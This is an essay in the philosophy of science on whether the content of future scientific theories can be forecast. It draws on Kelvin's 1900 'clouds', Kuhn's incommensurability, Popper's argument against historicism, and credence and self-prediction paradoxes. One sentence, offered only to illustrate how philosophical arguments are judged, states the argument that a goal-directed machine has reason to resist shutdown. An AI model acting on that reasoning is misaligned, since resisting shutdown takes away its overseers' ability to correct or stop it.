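# Can We Predict the Content of Future Scientific Theories?

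## What it would mean to predict a future theory

Philosophers of science ask whether people working within today's science can predict what a more developed science will contain. A theory's content consists of its concepts, the entities it posits, its laws, and the results that follow from them. Predicting an eclipse is different because astronomers do it with a theory they already have. In 1962, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the question harder by claiming that a new theory can differ from the old one in its concepts as well as its results. If so, today's scientists may lack the words to describe a future theory. The question also affects speculation about advanced AI (AI systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work, whatever their design), because nobody yet has a science of such systems.

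### What a physicist of 1900 could have said

On 27 April 1900 Lord Kelvin told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that two clouds hung over the theory of heat and light. The first, he wrote in *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (Kelvin, 1901), was the question of how the Earth can move through the ether, the elastic solid that physicists then thought carried light.

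The second cloud was the equipartition theorem, which assigns the same average share of energy, RT/2 per mole, to every independent way a molecule can hold it, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. A molecule of two atoms has seven such shares (three for travel, two for rotation, two for the vibration of the atoms against each other), so warming a mole of the gas by one degree should take 7R/2 of energy. Experimenters measured about 5R/2, as if the molecules did not vibrate at all (Montambaux, 2026, *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*). The mismatch was worse for larger molecules, which have more ways to vibrate.

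A careful physicist of 1900 could therefore have said a good deal about the theory to come. Equipartition would have to fail somewhere, and its replacement would have to give 5R/2 for two-atom gases while keeping the values that the theorem got right, 3R/2 for single-atom gases and 3R for solids. Kelvin wanted to deny the theorem, and his assistant William Anderson worked through more than five thousand molecular impacts to build the case against it. Lord Rayleigh, who had defended the theorem for twenty years, came closer to the truth. He wrote in a January 1900 paper, which Kelvin quotes, that the difficulty affected general dynamics and not just the theory of gases, and he wished for "some escape from the destructive simplicity of the general conclusion."

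Albert Einstein solved the problem in 1907. He assumed that a vibrating atom takes up energy only in steps, each proportional to the frequency of the vibration. In a cool gas most collisions are too weak to supply even one step, so vibration takes up almost no energy. Kelvin had spoken eight months before Max Planck first used energy steps. By 1930 physicists had gone much further and described a molecule by a wave function, a mathematical object from which they computed the probabilities of measurements. No one in 1900 could have included wave functions in a forecast, because the term had no meaning yet.

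Even people who knew the new formulas resisted the concept of quanta. Rayleigh wrote to the first Solvay Congress, a 1911 meeting in Brussels on radiation and quanta, that he found it difficult to regard the energy steps as an accurate picture of reality. At the same congress, Planck declined to use Einstein's light quanta. *Kelvin's clouds* (Passon, 2021) notes that historians still dispute whether Planck meant to quantise energy at all in 1900.

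Popular accounts make the physicists of 1900 look more complacent than they were. Passon checked thirteen retellings of Kelvin's lecture in textbooks and popular science and found every one inaccurate in some way. Kelvin never called the clouds small, and the remark that physics had nothing new left to discover appears nowhere in his writings. He knew where the problems were, but his list isn't good evidence of foresight, because people remember it only because both problems turned out to matter, and they rarely retell stories about lists of problems that came to nothing.

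### Five levels of content

Forecasts about science vary in how much detail they give, and arguments about whether forecasting is possible often go wrong because the two sides have different levels of detail in mind. We can distinguish five levels.

1. That a problem will be solved. Funders pay for fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful. As *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* points out, they only need good grounds to expect that the experiments will tell them.
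2. When it will be solved. Kelvin spoke of losing sight of his second cloud "in the beginning of the twentieth century". Einstein's paper came seven years after the lecture, which is about as well as so loose a date can do.
3. What constraints the answer must meet. Physicists knew how the total radiation of a hot body rises with temperature long before they knew the law for each frequency, and any candidate law had to agree with the total.
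4. Which entities or results it will contain. George Stoney estimated an elementary unit of electric charge from electrolysis experiments, and by 1891 he had named it the electron. J. J. Thomson discovered the particle in 1897.
5. The full theory, with its concepts. For the physics of 1930 this means quantum mechanics, wave function included. Nobody wrote such a forecast in 1900.

The radiation problem, whose history Montambaux traces, shows how much can be predicted at level 3. The unknown was u(ν, T), the energy density of the radiation at frequency ν inside a perfectly absorbing cavity at temperature T. Josef Stefan found by experiment in 1879 that the total over all frequencies grows as T⁴, and Ludwig Boltzmann derived the same law from thermodynamics in 1884. In 1893 Wilhelm Wien showed that u must have the form ν³f(ν/T), with f still unknown. The T⁴ law follows from this form, because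 substituting x = ν/T turns the integral of ν³f(ν/T) over all frequencies into T⁴ times the integral of x³f(x), which is a fixed number for any f that keeps it finite.

Physicists then tried candidates for f. Wien proposed a falling exponential in 1896. Rayleigh's formula of June 1900 made u proportional to ν²T, which also fits the required form, since ν²T is ν³ divided by ν/T. But its total over all frequencies is infinite, and Rayleigh saw that it could hold only at low frequencies. Over the following months experimenters in Berlin confirmed that Wien's exponential failed at those low frequencies, and in October Planck wrote down a third formula that worked at both low and high frequencies. The constraints of 1893 had narrowed the problem a lot, from an unknown function of two variables to an unknown function of one, but they had given no hint of energy steps.

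Level 4 can also come before level 5. In 1899 Planck noticed that Wien's formula contains a constant with the dimensions of action (energy multiplied by time), and he combined it with the speed of light and the gravitational constant to define natural units. He had a value for the central constant of quantum theory before anyone had connected it with quantisation.

### Rescher on detail and security

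The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew his line between levels 1 and 5. He saw no inherent problem in predicting that someone will make a certain discovery, but he thought the nature of the discovery was unfathomable in advance. He accepted that much of current knowledge will survive, including facts about the past (Caesar crossed the Rubicon) and, at least in rough form, stable facts about nature (the speed of sound, the molecular structure of water). But he thought no one could predict innovations, above all new concepts. The ancients could not even have wondered whether a sword contains carbon, because they had no concept of carbon. A related argument holds that predicting a discovery in detail amounts to making it, which would make level 5 logically impossible.

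Rescher added the general rule that, other things being equal, the more informative a forecast is, the less secure it is. In his example, someone who estimates a tree's height at around 25 feet is quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that figure, virtually certain that it is within 10, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards.

In the tree example, the rule follows from logic. Every height within 5 feet of 25 is also within 10 feet of 25, so the wider claim cannot be less probable than the narrower one. The five levels are only partly nested. A full theory includes its entities and the constraints it meets, so a level 5 forecast cannot be more probable than the level 3 and 4 forecasts it implies. But none of these forecasts implies a date. In 1890, the T⁴ constraint was far more secure than any guess about the year in which someone would find the radiation law,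 although dates are at level 2 and constraints at level 3. The levels are ordered by how much of the theory's content a forecast specifies, and only roughly by difficulty.

The tree example also leaves out the problem of missing concepts. The person looking at the tree already has the concept of height and can always give a wider range. A physicist in 1900 could not have reached the wave function by accepting a bigger margin of error, because physics did not yet have a quantity to put the margin around. This is the more serious of Rescher's two points. He similarly remarked that geologists can estimate how much gold remains in the ground because they know how big the Earth is, but nobody has a corresponding total for knowledge from which to estimate how much remains unknown.

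Rescher was arguing against Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who held that additions to a science matter less and less as inquiry goes on. If Peirce were right, forecasting would be easy, because future physics would be present physics with more decimal places. Rescher replied that new concepts keep overturning what looked settled, and the three decades after Kelvin's lecture support him. He probably went too far in adding that people cannot foresee even the questions of future science. The heat capacity of diatomic gases was an open question in 1900 and was still open for Einstein in 1907. Rescher's claim fits the questions of 1930 better, since many of them cannot be asked without the vocabulary of quantum mechanics.

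### Kuhn's cycle and scientific realism

Kuhn's account of when concepts stay the same and when they change starts from the paradigm, the exemplary achievements and shared assumptions that guide research in a field for a time. While a paradigm holds, researchers do what Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, called normal science. They solve the kinds of problems that the paradigm has taught them to recognise and expect to solve, and this work accumulates steadily. In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn wrote that normal science "does not aim at novelties of fact or theory and, when successful ..."

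Some problems resist solution, and Kuhn called the worrying ones anomalies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a crisis begins when researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with them. Competing versions of the paradigm multiply, the rules for an acceptable solution loosen, and sometimes a rival replaces the paradigm. That replacement is a scientific revolution. Kuhn thought that the new paradigm does not simply add to the old one. He also held that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure in their standards, their observations or the meanings of their terms.

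A revolution can also change the list of problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of Newton's theory, which many of his contemporaries rejected because it did not explain why masses attract each other. After physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating this as a scientific question until general relativity offered an answer. Physicists never resolved Kelvin's first cloud, the question of how the Earth moves through the ether, because they gave up the ether after special relativity. Even a modest forecast at level 1 can therefore fail because the problem disappears without being solved.

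Scientists working in a field find it hard to tell which stage comes next. Kuhn admitted in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that no sharp line separates an ordinary puzzle from an observation that counts against the theory. Rayleigh rightly suspected that the heat of gases was a problem for dynamics as a whole, but in 1900 he could not have shown that it was more than a difficult puzzle. The history also fits the cycle loosely. Planck started from new measurements of radiation at low frequencies, not from Kelvin's anomaly. Passon points out that physics in 1900 had no single dominant picture to overthrow, since many physicists had already turned from mechanical models to trying to base everything on electromagnetism.

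The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that Kuhn's contrast between normal science and revolution is too sharp, and a current dispute supports him. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder opposes the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, and would rather fund other work, such as high-precision measurements at low energies. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* treats it as ambiguous whether following her advice would be a revolution. The switch would follow from a failure to solve central problems, as in a crisis, but her alternatives come directly from existing physics.

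How much of present theories we should expect to survive depends partly on our view of scientific realism, which holds that mature, successful theories are at least approximately true. A realist therefore has reason to expect later theories to keep much of what present ones contain. Veli Virmajoki argued in *Understanding Futures of Science* (Journal of Futures Studies, 2022) that realism favours futures in which understanding improves piece by piece, while Kuhn's account favours futures with radical breaks. Kuhn compared science to evolution, which moves away from present pressures and has no fixed goal. If that is right, a forecaster cannot reason backwards from a truth on which science is bound to converge.

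Rescher also rejected realism, but he attacked a strong form of it, the claim that the world is exactly as present science describes it. His argument does less damage to the weaker claim that present science is approximately true. He himself expected the present account of water's molecular structure to survive in rough form, and a moderate realist would claim little more than the same for the better-tested theories.

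### Forecast, philosophical argument and fiction

Writing about advanced AI mixes kinds of claims that should be judged by different standards. A forecast is a claim about a future event that is precise enough for later events to show whether it was right, for example: "An AI system will prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2035." Checking this forecast requires knowing the date of any such proof and roughly agreeing on what counts as one.

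A philosophical argument succeeds if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. For example, someone might argue that a machine with almost any long-range goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. Waiting until a particular date will not settle whether this argument is sound. A critic has to find a false premise or a step that does not follow, and experiments matter only to the extent that they bear on a premise.

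The standard for fiction is whether its invented world is worth imagining and internally coherent. A novel about a machine that governs a city is not wrong just because nobody ever builds the machine.

*Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* quotes the historian David Staley, who distinguished a prediction, which states what the future will be, from a scenario, which explores what might be. By the definition above, a scenario becomes a forecast only when its author commits to an event and a date, or to a probability that others can score over many such claims.

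One text can contain all three. An essay might open with an invented scene in a laboratory in 2035, then argue from premises about goals to a conclusion about danger, and end by predicting when the first system of the kind it describes will appear. That prediction may turn out wrong even if the argument is sound, and finding a flaw in the argument does not show that the predicted date is wrong.

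## The argument that predicting a discovery is already making it

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict discoveries. He had a political target. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that laws or patterns of history let us predict the future of society, and he counted Plato, Marx and Spengler among its adherents. The preface contains a refutation in five steps:

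1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that predicts social development as theoretical physics predicts the motion of bodies.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

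Steps 1 and 2 are premises, and each later step is an inference from what comes before. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and finite resources. Malthus did not know what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population. (His failure shows that he missed these advances, which is weaker than showing that nobody could have foreseen them.)

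The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, we cannot already know today what we will learn only tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof, and said he had worked one out elsewhere. According to the preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, the argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

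Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the remark about tomorrow is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge we lack now, then we lack it now, but it doesn't follow that people will acquire any, or that we cannot predict what they will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will fail some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the future will probably bring surprises, but it bases this conjecture on past experience and denies that logic establishes it.

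I think that objection succeeds against the remark in the preface, so the premise needs other support. Philosophers have offered arguments about concepts, evidence and computation, and it matters a lot whether they work. Alexander Rosenberg, who wrote in 1993 on scientific innovation as a limit on social prediction, holds that a field adds to scientific knowledge only if its claims pass predictive tests. The physicist David Deutsch later used Popper's argument to distinguish prediction from prophecy.

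### Describing a concept means having it

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument about concepts in *After Virtue*, with a story he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster finds words for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

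MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention or discovery that essentially consists of working out a radically new concept. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* quotes his reason: "a necessary part of the prediction is the present elaboration of the very concept".

For theories that need a new concept, this rules out forecasts at level 5 (the full theory), and at level 4 (entities and results) when the entity can only be described with the new concept. Forecasts at levels 1 to 3 are still possible. The man in the story could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that it would have to work on rough ground. Physicists in 1893 were in a similar position with Wien's unknown function f.

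MacIntyre's condition that the discovery consist *essentially* in a new concept also excludes a good deal of science. Once someone has described a wheel, it only has to be built, but Thomson still had to discover the electron after Stoney had named it. Someone who had predicted in 1892 that a physicist would find the particle would have made a level 4 forecast without making the discovery.

Einstein's assumption of 1907 is a more awkward case. A physicist in 1900 already had every word in the sentence "a vibrating atom takes up energy only in fixed steps". MacIntyre is right that writing that sentence then would have meant having Einstein's idea early, but the physicist could have written it without knowing that it was true. A defender of Popper needs a further argument to get from having the idea to knowing that it is true.

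### Grounds for the forecast are grounds for the theory

Maurice Finocchiaro gave a version of this argument in 1973 that concerns evidence and applies even when the forecaster has all the concepts she needs. As *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* presents it, a forecaster predicts a discovery D because a theory T implies it. A theory cannot be more credible than its consequences, so sufficient reason to believe T is already sufficient reason to believe D. If she doesn't yet believe D, she therefore lacks sufficient reason to believe T, and T cannot justify a confident forecast. Observing D might later convince her of T, but by then D has already been discovered.

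Someone in 1900 might have predicted that physicists would find that atoms take up energy in steps. According to the argument, she was guessing unless her reasons were good enough to make the prediction secure, and reasons that good would also have been enough for physicists to accept the steps at once.

She might try to avoid this conclusion by basing her prediction on evidence about people. Perhaps she knows nothing about atoms, but she knows that a very reliable physicist has finished a paper on the subject and has told a friend what it concludes. This doesn't help much, because evidence that reliable people will accept a claim is also evidence that the claim is true. She can predict that scientists will accept a theory without believing it herself only if she expects them to be wrong. A sociologist, for example, could predict that a field will adopt a fashionable theory while thinking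 the theory false. This would still be predicting the growth of "knowledge" in Popper's sense, because, as Mises Wire explains, he used the word for roughly what people accept as part of science. Finocchiaro's argument doesn't rule out this kind of forecast.

The argument has two other weaknesses. First, scientists often say they have discovered something they already had good reason to expect, as they did when they detected the Higgs boson in 2012. Second, the argument treats justification as all or nothing, although forecasters usually have only partial justification for their predictions. Restating the argument in terms of probabilities makes it more exact, but also much less of an obstacle to prediction.

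### The probabilistic version

Credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a physicist gives a theory T a credence of 0.10, and an experiment next year may produce a result E. She thinks E has a probability of 0.9 if T is true and 0.1 if T is false. Her probability for E is then

P(E) = 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Half of that 0.18 comes from the case in which T is true, so seeing E should raise her credence in T to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. If E fails to appear, her credence should fall to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. The two possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must add up to her present one:

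P(T) = P(E)P(T|E) + P(not-E)P(T|not-E) = 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 ≈ 0.10.

So she can predict that she will change her mind, and that her credence will move by about 14 percentage points on average. But she cannot expect it to rise on balance, because the small chance of a large rise exactly offsets the large chance of a small fall. If she did, she would already have a reason to raise it.

This is Finocchiaro's point in terms of degrees of belief, and it doesn't rule out any of the five levels. Our physicist can publish a level 4 forecast, 18 per cent for the result and 10 per cent for the theory, without having discovered anything. But the formula limits her confidence, because a forecaster who expects sound evidence to establish a theory must already be nearly as confident in the theory itself. If she were 95 per cent sure that evidence would raise her credence in T to 0.99, her credence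 would already have to be at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If her credence in T is 0.10, she can give a probability of at most 0.10/0.99, or about 10 per cent, to evidence raising it to 0.99.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a more general rule, the reflection principle, which says how a person's present opinions should fit her own future ones:

P_now(T | P_later(T) = r) = r.

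In words, on the supposition that her later credence in T will be r, her credence in T now should also be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives back the rule that her present credence equals the expected value of her later one. The principle makes sense only if she expects to change her mind by learning. For example, someone who expects to be drunk at midnight shouldn't adopt now the opinions about her driving that she will hold then.

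It also requires her to have a credence in T now, and for that she must be able to state T. A physicist in 1900 could not state the claim that a wave function describes a molecule. She had no credence in it, not even a credence of 0, because it wasn't among the claims she had opinions about. The reflection principle therefore put no limit on how much her opinions might change once somebody stated the theory. She could have reserved some credence for "a theory that nobody has stated yet", but she couldn't have said how likely a given measurement would be if that theory were true, which the formula requires.

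So the two arguments cover different cases. MacIntyre's argument shows that a forecaster can't fully describe a theory that needs new concepts. If she can already state a theory, she can use the credence formula to work out how confident her forecast may be.

### Popper's proof that no predictor can foresee all its own results

In 1982, Popper published the proof he had promised in *The Open Universe*. It is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict all its own future results by scientific methods. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* quotes Popper's description of the predictor, which knows all the laws of physics and can do all the relevant mathematics but is a physical part of the system it is trying to predict.

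1. At noon, somebody asks the predictor for a complete description of its own state at one o'clock, including every result it will have reached by then.
2. Every prediction needs starting conditions, so the predictor must first describe its own state at noon. This takes time, and the description becomes part of its memory, so its state changes while it works.
3. It must then work out everything it will do between noon and one o'clock. But what it will be doing is answering this question, so it has to trace its own calculation step by step, including the tracing.
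4. A calculation that has to reproduce each of its own steps cannot get ahead of itself. The full answer is ready at one o'clock at the earliest, when it is no longer a prediction.
5. Several predictors that exchange results make up one larger predictor, and steps 1 to 4 apply to it too. So no society can predict all its own future knowledge.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks. A short program can print its own complete text, so a machine can contain a description of itself. The proof depends on step 4, which in turn depends on asking the machine for a complete description. A machine that has nothing to do until one o'clock can correctly predict that it will be idle until then.

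Popper had published three earlier versions of the argument in 1950, and Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, found none of them fully convincing. Two concern the limits of a predictor that must describe its own act of describing and store enough information about itself, but Rummens and Cuypers wanted a result that would hold even for a predictor with unlimited computing power. The third uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent system of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Popper asked whether a computer could predict if it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it would then hold. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that returns an error message whenever it meets a mathematical question, and anyone could predict the error message.

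They prefer a much simpler case. A predictor must print a prediction P, either 0 or 1, of what a second system will do later. The second system sees the printout and always does the opposite. A correct prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution. The second system needs no free will, since a few lines of code are enough. More knowledge doesn't help the predictor. If it prints 0 whenever it cannot find a consistent answer, then everybody, including the predictor, knows that it will print 0 and that the second system will do 1. The predictor still cannot print the correct answer, because printing 1 would make the second system do 0.

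David Wolpert proved related results for computers in general. One theorem in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* states that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because it cannot output the opposite of its own output. If it is asked "Will your answer to this question be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. According to *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, the impossibility remains even when the input contains the correct value, which doesn't help the predictor that always prints 0 either.

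In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert applied the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary intellect, which can calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. He concluded that no intellect inside a universe could reliably predict that universe's future, even if the universe were deterministic. Adding a second intellect to handle the questions the first can't answer correctly doesn't help, nor does adding an overseer to choose between them, because the theorem also applies to the whole group. Popper's proof likewise extends from a single predictor to a society.

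Philosophers disagree about where the paradox comes from. Rummens and Cuypers attribute it to the prediction's physical effect on the thing predicted, so on their view an observer outside the universe could still foresee everything. Takács replies that once a prediction affects its target, predictor and target form one system, so the task becomes self-prediction, which she considers impossible on logical grounds. She follows Gijsbers, who derives the paradox from Alan Turing's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

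### How much of science the proof covers

The more pressing issue for Popper's second premise is how many forecasts the proof excludes. The proof shows that every predictor gets at least one thing wrong or reports it too late. As the abstract of *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) puts his thesis, nobody can *completely* predict the growth of knowledge from within the world. This is compatible with predicting a great many discoveries. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) makes the related criticism that Popper's and Wolpert's notions suit the physical world as a whole much better than particular processes, because both require the predictor to be part of its own environment.

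The paradox of P = not-P also requires that the thing being predicted react to the forecast, and the subject matter of physics doesn't. The heat capacity of oxygen was about 5R/2 regardless of what Kelvin said about it. Scientists do react to forecasts, but a forecast usually helps them. If someone tells a laboratory's staff that a certain particle exists, they will probably look for it sooner.

In politics, however, people often have a motive to prove a forecaster wrong. McDonough observes that capitalists could learn about the faults of capitalism from Marx's own books, then change their practices and avoid the revolution he predicted. So the computational results support Popper's step 3, about history, more directly than they support the second premise, from which he wanted to derive it.

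They also do not pick out any of the five levels. A level 2 forecast that a laboratory will announce its result in May fails if the director reads it and waits until June. A level 5 forecast may escape the paradox if nobody has a motive to defeat it, although MacIntyre's argument can still apply. The proof does rule out a society forecasting everything it will come to know.

### Forecasts that stop short of the discovery

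Peter Urbach asked in 1978 whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. One way to test the second premise is to look for forecasts that predict new knowledge without making the discovery.

The simplest case is an outsider who already has the knowledge. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a secret encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found independently in 1977. In 1975 Cocks could have predicted in full detail, at level 5, that academic cryptographers would find his method, and they would still have had to discover it. Popper could accept this, because his premise concerns discoveries that are new to everyone, and Cocks had already made this one. But the claim that nobody can predict a single group's discoveries is false.

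*The Open Universe* contains two replies to the suggestion that an outsider who lacks the knowledge could predict the discovery. The first is that, to predict reliably what other people will think of, she would need to know most of what they know and whatever else might influence them, which in practice would take superhuman powers. This difficulty is practical rather than logical. The second reply is that she would have to keep the forecast secret, since telling them would give them the idea. Whether she keeps it secret depends on what she learns in the meantime, so she would again have to predict her own future knowledge. This reply is stronger, but she could lock the forecast in a safe, and although nobody can be certain that she will leave it there, forecasters rarely need certainty.

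Someone might also predict the words of a discovery without understanding them. Imagine a neuroscientist who scans a physicist's brain and works out which marks he will put on paper next spring. Popper replied that if she can predict the marks, she can write them down today, and they can have their effects today. This is true, but it doesn't show that the forecaster must have the concept, as MacIntyre claimed, because the neuroscientist can write the marks without understanding them. If another physicist reads the page, the discovery happens when he understands it.

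The harder part of making such a prediction is having grounds for it. A machine that printed every possible page of text would also print the first page of Einstein's 1907 paper, but nobody would call that a forecast, because nothing would distinguish that page from the others. The neuroscientist has a reason to pick out her page, but it comes from scanning a physicist who, if the scan is good enough, is already well on the way to the discovery.

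Forecasts that give a range of answers are more practical. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three rival theories a credence of 0.3, and only one theory can be right. She should be 90 per cent sure that one of the three is correct, although she thinks each is more likely false than true. If she trusts experimenters to settle the matter, she can forecast with some confidence that physicists will accept one of the three, without having discovered which. This forecast is consistent with both MacIntyre's argument and the credence formula.

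The danger is that the list is incomplete. In the summer of 1900, a list of the known formulas for heat radiation would have left out Planck's.

Finally, a forecaster can predict one part of a theory. The value of 5R/2 for two-atom gases is an example at level 3, and Einstein and others still had nearly all the work to do after it was known. Mises Wire mentions people who foresaw television in the early twentieth century without understanding how to build one. It also points out that Popper's conclusion requires more than he proved. Even if nobody can know every important future development, somebody might know one, and the one that matters to a Marxist is the end of capitalism.

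Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics in 2004, but concluded that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism. A plausible reason is that the support for Popper's first premise, about the influence of knowledge on history, comes from the past. To rule out predictions about the future, he must assume that knowledge will keep growing and changing society. That assumption is itself a forecast about history, and it includes a very general forecast at level 1, that scientists will solve some problems that are still unsolved.

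## What incommensurability prevents a forecaster from saying

MacIntyre's argument covers only theories that need new concepts, so its importance depends on how often such theories appear and how much of each theory the new concepts affect. Kuhn's claim of incommensurability bears on both questions. Kuhn was comparing pairs of theories that historians already had, so it takes further premises to conclude that nobody working under an old theory could have foreseen its successor.

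Kuhn borrowed the word "incommensurability" from geometry. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but we can still compare the two lengths to any number of decimal places. Marletta (2013), in *Truth and Historicism in Kuhn's Thesis of Methodological Incommensurability*, quotes Kuhn making this point against critics who thought he had said rival theories could not be compared.

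### Standards, perception and meaning

In 1962 Kuhn used "incommensurability" for three differences between paradigms. One was a difference in standards for which problems a theory must solve and what counts as a solution. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. They also used it to explain why metals resemble one another, since they thought all metals contained it. A chemist in 1770 might have predicted that the next theory of burning would explain the resemblance better. But Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory left it unexplained, and chemists had no explanation for a long time.

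Kuhn later softened this part of the claim. By the 1970s he held that scientists on both sides of a revolution share five values (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) but may weigh them differently. A forecaster can therefore expect future scientists to prefer accurate theories, though she can't say how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler one.

Kuhn also thought that training changes what scientists perceive. An Aristotelian watching a stone swing on a string saw the string keeping the stone from its natural fall, while a Newtonian sees a pendulum. This makes it risky to predict how later scientists will describe an observation. A forecaster can still predict that a stone on a one-metre string will take about two seconds to swing out and back.

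The remaining difference was in the meaning of "planet". Astronomers who followed Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and the followers of Copernicus did the opposite. Because both used the same word, they could easily think they were disagreeing about one class of things when each had a different class in mind.

Paul Feyerabend introduced the term into philosophy of science in the same year as Kuhn. He applied it only to meaning, but his claim was more sweeping than Kuhn's. He thought that a general theory of nature gives meaning to all the words scientists use to report their observations. If so, no prediction from one such theory can logically agree or conflict with a prediction from a rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists could still test such theories. For example, Einstein predicted how tiny grains in a liquid should jitter,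 and experiments confirmed his prediction, but the older thermodynamics could not explain the jitter.

If Feyerabend was right, a scientific revolution could change the meaning of every sentence in a forecast and in the measurement reports used to check it. Kuhn, by contrast, later insisted he had only ever meant that some words change meaning.

### How Kuhn narrowed his claim

Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how Kuhn narrowed the claim. Around 1970 Kuhn began to treat incommensurability as a problem of translation and dropped standards and perception from the definition. By 1983 he was claiming only that a small group of terms, defined through one another, has no equivalent in the other theory. In the chemistry of phlogiston, the group included "phlogiston", "principle" and "element". Most other words kept their meanings, so people could compare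 many statements of the two theories directly.

Sankey adds that a term can change its meaning and still be translatable, because a translator who lacks a matching word can often use a phrase. Translation fails only if speakers of one language cannot define the other's term, even with a long description.

Kuhn's later account of incommensurability was meant to explain why people sometimes can't accommodate a discovery just by adding a word to their vocabulary. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), he limited the claim to terms for kinds of things, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". He proposed that two kinds in the same vocabulary may share members only if one contains the other, as animals contain dogs. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, for example. If people met a creature that seemed to be both, they would have to redraw the classification rather than just add a third word.

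Suppose a follower of Ptolemy wants to add the Copernican sense of "planet" to his vocabulary and keep his own. Both kinds include Mars, but neither contains the other, since the Sun belongs only to the old kind and the Earth only to the new one. Mars would fall under two sets of laws, and he would expect it to circle both the Earth and the Sun. To state the Copernican claim that planets travel around the Sun, he has to give up the old kind, at least while he speaks as a Copernican.

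Kuhn took an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis* and *paillasson*, but none means exactly what "mat" means in English. A French speaker can describe any particular cat on a mat, but according to Kuhn no single French sentence is true in all and only the cases where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. The example is a little weak, because a French speaker could list the kinds of covering and join them with "or". This is harder to do with scientific kinds because laws apply to them.

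### What a physicist of 1900 could say about mass

Kuhn's best-known example is the word "mass". For a physicist in 1900 who used Newton's mechanics, the mass m of a body was the amount of matter in it. It was the same at every speed, and multiplying it by the velocity v gave the body's momentum, p = mv. In special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, the momentum is instead

p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²),

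where c is the speed of light. Lecture slides from NYU group the square root with m and define a relativistic mass, m_R = m/√(1 − v²/c²), which grows with speed. Most physicists today use "mass" for m alone, the mass of a body at rest. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres per second, m_R is larger than m by five parts in a billion.

A physicist in 1900 could have stated many results of special relativity. For example, Newton's mechanics predicts that an electron accelerated from rest through 500,000 volts will reach about 140 per cent of the speed of light, while Einstein's predicts about 86 per cent. Physicists in 1900 already had the concepts of electron, volt and speed, so one of them could have stated the 86 per cent figure, although he would have had no good reason to choose it. William Bertozzi timed such electrons in an experiment published in 1964 and found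 about 87 per cent.

In 1904, a year before Einstein published special relativity, Hendrik Lorentz derived one of its important equations without its new concepts. He worked out that a moving electron should resist sideways deflection more strongly by exactly the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Lorentz believed in the ether and thought this happened because electrons contract as they move through it, an explanation that physicists later gave up. Kuhn remarked in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that Einstein saw evidence against the accepted theories where Lorentz saw puzzles to solve within them.

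Other sentences of relativity make sense in the old vocabulary but are false according to the old theory, such as "A kilogram of water gains mass when heated." Heating it from freezing to boiling adds about five billionths of a gram. The physicist of 1900 would have denied this, because heating adds no matter, but he would have understood the claim and known that a sensitive enough balance could test it.

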